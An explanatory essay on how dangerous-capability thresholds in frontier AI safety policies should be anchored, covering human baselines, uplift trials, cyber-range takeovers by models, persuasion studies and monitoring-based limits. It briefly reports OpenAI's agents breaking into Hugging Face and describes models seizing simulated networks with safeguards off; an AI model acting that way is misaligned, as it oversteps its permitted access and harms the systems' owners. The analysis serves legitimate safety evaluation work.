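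A more basic limitation is that METR's time horizon measures how difficult a model's tasks are, not how the model compares with people on them, so it can't show on its own that a model is superhuman. Suppose ten professionals attempt a task and four succeed, in 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours. METR's method ignores the six failures and records a task of about 3.5 hours. A model that succeeds at this task half the time is more reliable than the professionals, only 40 percent of whom succeeded. If all ten had succeeded and the recorded time were the same, the model would be far less reliable than they were. The time horizon alone can't distinguish these cases.

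The comparison also depends on what the people knew beforehand. METR says its times fit a new employee or freelancer better than someone who already knows the project, and probably overestimate how long an expert would need at work. If professionals in 2026 used AI assistants to finish an eight-hour task in two hours, new measurements would cut the task's length by three quarters, even though neither the task nor the model had changed. METR would have to keep the old times to preserve the scale, and those times would then reflect how people used to work.

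### Keeping records of the people

If an operator publishes only a human average, no one can correct it later. Storing each attempt with its date, its conditions and an anonymous code for the person lets other researchers compare the same people across years and count the failures.

The record should include pay because it can change how people work. METR rewarded its professionals for speed or success, and attempts could fail because someone gave up or reached the eight-hour limit. A person paid for speed might abandon a difficult task they could have finished. The average would then leave out a long completion time, making the task look shorter.

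For games, the operator should store the moves as well as the results. Regan and Haworth could compare players from 1976 with players from 2009 because tournament players write down their moves and collectors had kept the records. A games site that saves its visitors' moves can use a stronger program to evaluate those moves years later, even if none of the visitors return.

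## How thresholds for dangerous capabilities should be anchored

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies promising to add safeguards, or to stop work, once an AI system reaches a stated level of ability in an area such as biology or hacking. That level is called a dangerous-capability threshold, and its anchor determines when the promise takes effect. The stakes are therefore higher than in chess, where wrongly calling a system superhuman does little harm.

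### What the thresholds compare a system with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" in either of the first two areas needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" in any area also needs them during development. OpenAI aims to prevent severe harm, by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

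The High threshold for biology concerns uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with the means they already had. A model reaches it if it helps novices create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do without human help. The model must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

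For AI research, OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The first criterion doesn't specify which scientists the agent must surpass, so it could mean the average OpenAI researcher or the best scientist alive. The second is much more precise because it gives a number and a date. But OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because the speed-up becomes visible only after research has accelerated, so any advance warning would have to come from the vaguer first criterion.

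Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) defines its misuse thresholds mainly by uplift. For example, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. The framework also has an exploratory level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. Its highest level for AI research uses employees as the baseline, and requires a model to be able to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

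Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls these an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, also combined different anchors. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so the 2025 wording shows how it chose its anchors but doesn't describe its current obligations.

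The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers to define their own tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The EU AI Act, the law behind the code, also uses an anchor with no human reference. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That number is fixed, but models trained with that much computation become more capable as training methods improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on such compute thresholds.

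| Anchor | Examples | How the anchor can move |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers or experts | OpenAI's superhuman research scientist; Google's automation of any research team; Anthropic's entry-level researcher (2025) | People get better tools, or their jobs change |
| Uplift over existing means | OpenAI's help for novices compared with 2021 tools; Google's uplift over a baseline without generative AI; OpenAI's fivefold speed-up over 2024 | The old baseline becomes hard to recreate, or a newer one replaces it |
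| Absolute outcome | OpenAI's exploitation of hardened critical systems | The targets become easier or harder to attack |

None of these thresholds uses a pooled human rating, or a rating of any kind.

Thresholds based on comparisons with employees can also drift. If Google's researchers hand their routine work to AI, the team will be left with the work AI does badly. A model that could have replaced the whole 2024 team might not be able to replace the 2027 team, even though it would have automated most of what the team used to do. The cost condition can also effectively lower the threshold. A model that does the team's work at three times the cost stays below the threshold until computing prices fall by two-thirds, then crosses it without any gain in ability.

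### A rule that triggers at 200 points

A regulator could easily base a threshold on a leaderboard. Suppose AI systems attack simulated computer networks, volunteers defend them, and the leaderboard pools all the volunteers into one human entry. The regulator could then require extra safeguards for any system that leads the human entry by 200 Elo points.

The volunteers could be the two groups from the earlier example, students rated 1200 and security professionals rated 1800. The table shows how the leads of two AI systems, rated 1700 and 1900, change with the share of games each group plays.

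| Who plays | Lead of the 1700 system | Lead of the 1900 system |
|---|---|---|
| Students play 80 percent of games | 275 (rule triggers) | 411 (rule triggers) |
| Each group plays half | 110 | 253 (rule triggers) |
| Professionals play 80 percent of games | −16 | 154 |

With an even mix, the 1700 system is well short of the trigger. If a university set the exercise as homework, students could play more than about 68 percent of the games, and the system would then pass the trigger even though neither it nor any volunteer had improved.

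The reverse case is more dangerous. When professionals play most of the games, the 1700 system ranks slightly below the human entry and looks harmless. It still beats the students in 95 percent of games, and the defenders at a small company or local hospital may be closer to the students' level than to the professionals'. Even the 1900 system, which beats the professionals in 64 percent of games, doesn't trigger the rule. So a weaker system can trigger the rule with one set of volunteers while a stronger system doesn't with another.

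A developer could exploit this without falsifying anything, by sponsoring a tournament for professionals on the leaderboard and waiting for the human rating to rise. A rival or a campaign group could lower it by bringing in beginners. The frozen opponents described earlier would catch drift in the rating scale, but they wouldn't prevent either tactic, because the human entry really would be playing better or worse.

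### A network with no planted way in

Testing for an absolute outcome avoids the problem of choosing volunteers. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

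The hardest network is called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately include a way in, so an attacker has to find one they missed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure problem stopping its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

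GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The median run cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions limit what we can conclude from this result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face the safeguards, and a well-run company might notice an intruder within five hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

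OpenAI had applied its own Critical threshold three months earlier, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. The model scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this second test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found complete routes through both.

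OpenAI reached this conclusion without ranking the model against human hackers, but it still had to decide whether a browser and an operating system counted as "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the threshold doesn't define "many". An absolute threshold can therefore be imprecise even if it doesn't use a human baseline. The Zero Energy result adds evidence on the other half of the threshold, which concerns whole attacks on a hardened target. The AI Security Institute thinks this result supports the Critical rating for both models.

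Difficulty labels are another weakness. The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Challenge level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra clearly improved on its predecessor at the first three levels, but it did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. GPT-6 Astra would fall below a threshold of 35 percent success on Medium challenges, even though it exceeds that rate on Hard ones. A policy would do better to name the individual systems that a model has broken into.

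### Debate champions and canvassers

Persuasion is harder to test this way because the outcome is a change in a person, and people's willingness to change their minds depends on the subject and the setting. This makes it attractive to compare AI systems with skilled persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

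The canvassers and debate champions both have a recognized skill, so a lead over either group is much easier to interpret than a lead over anonymous volunteers. The canvassers are the better choice for a threshold because they persuade people for a living and the donations were real money. Debate champions train to win over judges who expect an argument, so beating them is weaker evidence about persuading a voter or an investor. Neither comparison includes the best fraudsters.

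It is unclear what a developer should do with such a result. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi recalls that the first version had a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, and finds OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion unconvincing. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it handles persuasion through other means, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

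That old threshold was so high that a system could outperform every canvasser in the world without reaching it. Google's level for harmful manipulation is lower, but it requires additional expected harm on a severe scale, which success in raising charity donations doesn't show. A system that persuades better than professionals can thus fall outside both companies' critical thresholds. That might be reasonable if persuasion rarely leads to severe harm, but the developers would have to support that claim with evidence about harm, because a comparison with humans can't establish it.

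### Novices in a laboratory

Measuring uplift requires a different design, in which researchers compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use large language models (LLMs) and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

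Only 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, or about four people and five people respectively. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, but even that difference could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

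The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no dangerous help. With so few successes, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. The tested models are also more than a year old, and the result can't be carried over to those of late 2026.

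Language models had already scored well on written biology tests when the trial began. They could have crossed a threshold based on those scores long before they gave novices much practical help, because handling cells and liquids takes skills that a written test doesn't measure.

OpenAI's threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, but the trial's control group used the internet of 2025, which had four more years of videos, papers and discussions. If that extra material helped the control group, the trial understates uplift over the 2021 baseline. Nobody can give volunteers the internet of 2021, and each year it becomes harder to find novices who have never learned anything from a chatbot. Google's baseline without generative AI is easier to arrange but less definite, because Google doesn't specify which year's other tools people may use.

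Replacing the old baseline with current technology would make trials simpler but the threshold much weaker. Suppose novices succeed 5 percent of the time with 2021 tools, and each of six successive models raises the success rate by a fifth over the previous one. Every developer could truthfully report a small uplift, yet the success rate would have tripled to 15 percent. Google's framework permits a similar comparison later, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the additional risk from releasing its own likely to be low. That may be true of one release, but the comparison doesn't measure the total change since 2021.

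### Why compare with people at all?

The simplest argument for human comparisons is that legislators and company boards can understand them. Most would understand "better than professional canvassers" with little explanation, but not a success rate on 20 flaws in V8. Human experts also have a track record that helps in estimating harm. Police and insurers know roughly what skilled hackers have stolen and how long it took them, so a system that matches those hackers can probably do at least that much damage if it has the same access.

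Human ability matters most directly when people are the defence. Whether an intruder succeeds depends on the security staff, and whether a fraud works depends on the victim. The same applies to the people who supervise AI systems. A network test without defenders doesn't measure this part of the danger, and adding defenders means choosing which ones to use.

The argument against anchoring thresholds to expert skill is that harm also depends on cost, speed and the number of copies. A system can be cheap and widely copied long before it is as good as an expert. Suppose a fraudster speaks to 50 people a day and persuades 10 percent of them, or 5 people. An AI system that persuades only 1 percent would rank far below the fraudster on persuasion, but if it held 100,000 conversations a day, it would defraud 1,000 people.

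For attackers who can try again, the relevant figure is the average cost of a success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

A hacking system with a 5 percent success rate at $168 per attempt would cost an average of $3,360 per break-in. That could be worthwhile for a criminal who expects to make $10,000 from each one, even if a human expert succeeds nine times out of ten.

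Defenders can change this calculation by detecting failed attempts. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, 20 attempts on the same network have a 64 percent chance of at least one success, so cheap, unskilled attacks are most dangerous on unmonitored networks. If security staff detect the first failure and block the attacker for good, the chance stays at 5 percent and the attacker has to move on to other targets. Skill per attempt, which a rating measures, then matters more, so comparisons with expert defenders are most useful for monitored networks.

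A system can also be far above human level without being dangerous. Chess and Go programs have outplayed the best people for years, and no threshold covers them. Even in biology, a model might design experiments better than any scientist while its user lacks equipment or can't keep cells alive. Human parity therefore doesn't mark the level below which a system is safe or the level at which severe harm becomes possible.

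These arguments support defining the threshold by the damage that matters, such as control of a network, and including in the test the people who would normally try to prevent that damage.

### Limits that rise with human ability

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its system could pass each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

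A limit anchored to human ability rises as people improve. This makes sense if people become better at supervising AI, since they can then safely handle a stronger system. It is risky if the improvement comes from AI. Suppose developers agree that no system may be rated more than 200 points above the best people, and an AI assistant makes those people 300 points better. If the human reference includes the assistant, the limit also rises by 300 points, which permits a stronger assistant, which raises the limit again. Genewein and colleagues avoided this loop in their definition of superintelligence by allowing the human experts only the technology of 2010. A safety limit would need a similar cut-off, or at least a separate test of whether people can supervise the system when the assistant is wrong.

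OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower score is better. On a fixed set of text that the model hasn't seen, perplexity doesn't depend on who else takes the test, so it doesn't drift as ratings in a pool do. But it has no obvious human level. People don't normally assign probabilities to the next word, and someone who did it badly might still be an excellent engineer or spy. The hard part would be deciding which perplexity corresponds to which lead over people.

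The proposal gives no number for the first limit, but OpenAI suggests that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is close to an outcome, so it would be a better anchor than perplexity. Evaluators could test it by having named groups of people look for harmful actions in a model's records. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of imposing no limits at all. That is too harsh on the idea of a monitoring test, but fair as long as the limit has no number and no one to enforce it.

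### What a threshold should specify

A threshold that different evaluators can apply in the same way needs at least five parts. The table gives an example for network attacks, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The system gains full control of a stated network in more than 10 percent of runs |
| Dated human group | Teams of three defenders, each with at least five years of professional experience, recruited in March 2027 |
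| Conditions | Misuse safeguards off; at most $1,000 and 24 hours per run; defenders use the tools that were standard in March 2027 |
| Margin of error | The threshold applies unless the evaluator can rule out a success rate above 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence |
| Re-anchoring | If the network or the defenders change, the evaluator tests the same systems under the old and new versions and publishes both results |

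This threshold includes a human group because defenders affect the outcome. A threshold for designing a weapon without human help wouldn't need one. Where people are part of the test, the evaluator should record a separate result for each person or team, so that keen volunteers can't dominate the total. The evaluator should also choose defenders like those an attacker would really face. Testing only against the staff of a large bank would greatly understate the danger to hospitals and small companies.

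Test conditions alone can decide the result. A system with safeguards on may refuse to attack, in which case the test measures whether it refuses rather than whether it is able to attack. Developers need to measure both, since the system's ability indicates what would happen if someone stole the model or bypassed its safeguards. The test also needs a spending limit, because a system that fails on a $50 budget may succeed on a $500 one. A second threshold, tested without defenders, would cover targets that nobody is watching.

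Because of the margin of error, a system that fails all 12 runs could still have a true success rate of 22 percent. Ruling out 10 percent takes 29 failures in a row, and ruling out 1 percent takes 299. At $168 per run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, which is very little for a company that trains such models. Human defenders make the test far more expensive. If each run lasts five hours and needs a team of three, 299 runs would take 4,485 hours of professional work, and 29 runs would take 435. An evaluator could use many runs without defenders to look for rare successes, and fewer runs with defenders to learn how often people stop an attack.

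Waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of a threshold. Google sets earlier "alert thresholds" so that it can respond before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI also acted before it was certain about Astra. It determined on 7 August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model with tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

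A framework should define the response to crossing a threshold as precisely as the threshold itself. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the company paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement about Astra. OpenAI had added safeguards by then and judged them sufficient, but the framework doesn't define a Critical standard for safeguards, so outsiders can't check that judgment against it.

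Thresholds have to be re-anchored because networks and defenders change. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect more capable models. A developer revising its framework should keep the old threshold in force for any model already close to it, so that a change of wording can't determine whether the model meets the threshold.

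When a test changes, the right trigger depends on why it changed. Suppose a system takes over the old network in 40 percent of runs and a better-protected one in 10 percent. The odds of success have fallen by a factor of six, so under the logistic formula behind Elo, a trigger of 10 percent on the old network represents the same ability as one of about 1.8 percent on the new network. If only the test network has improved, the trigger should drop to 1.8 percent. If real companies have adopted the same protections, that ability has become less dangerous and the trigger can stay at 10 percent, but the evaluator would need evidence about those companies before choosing the higher figure.
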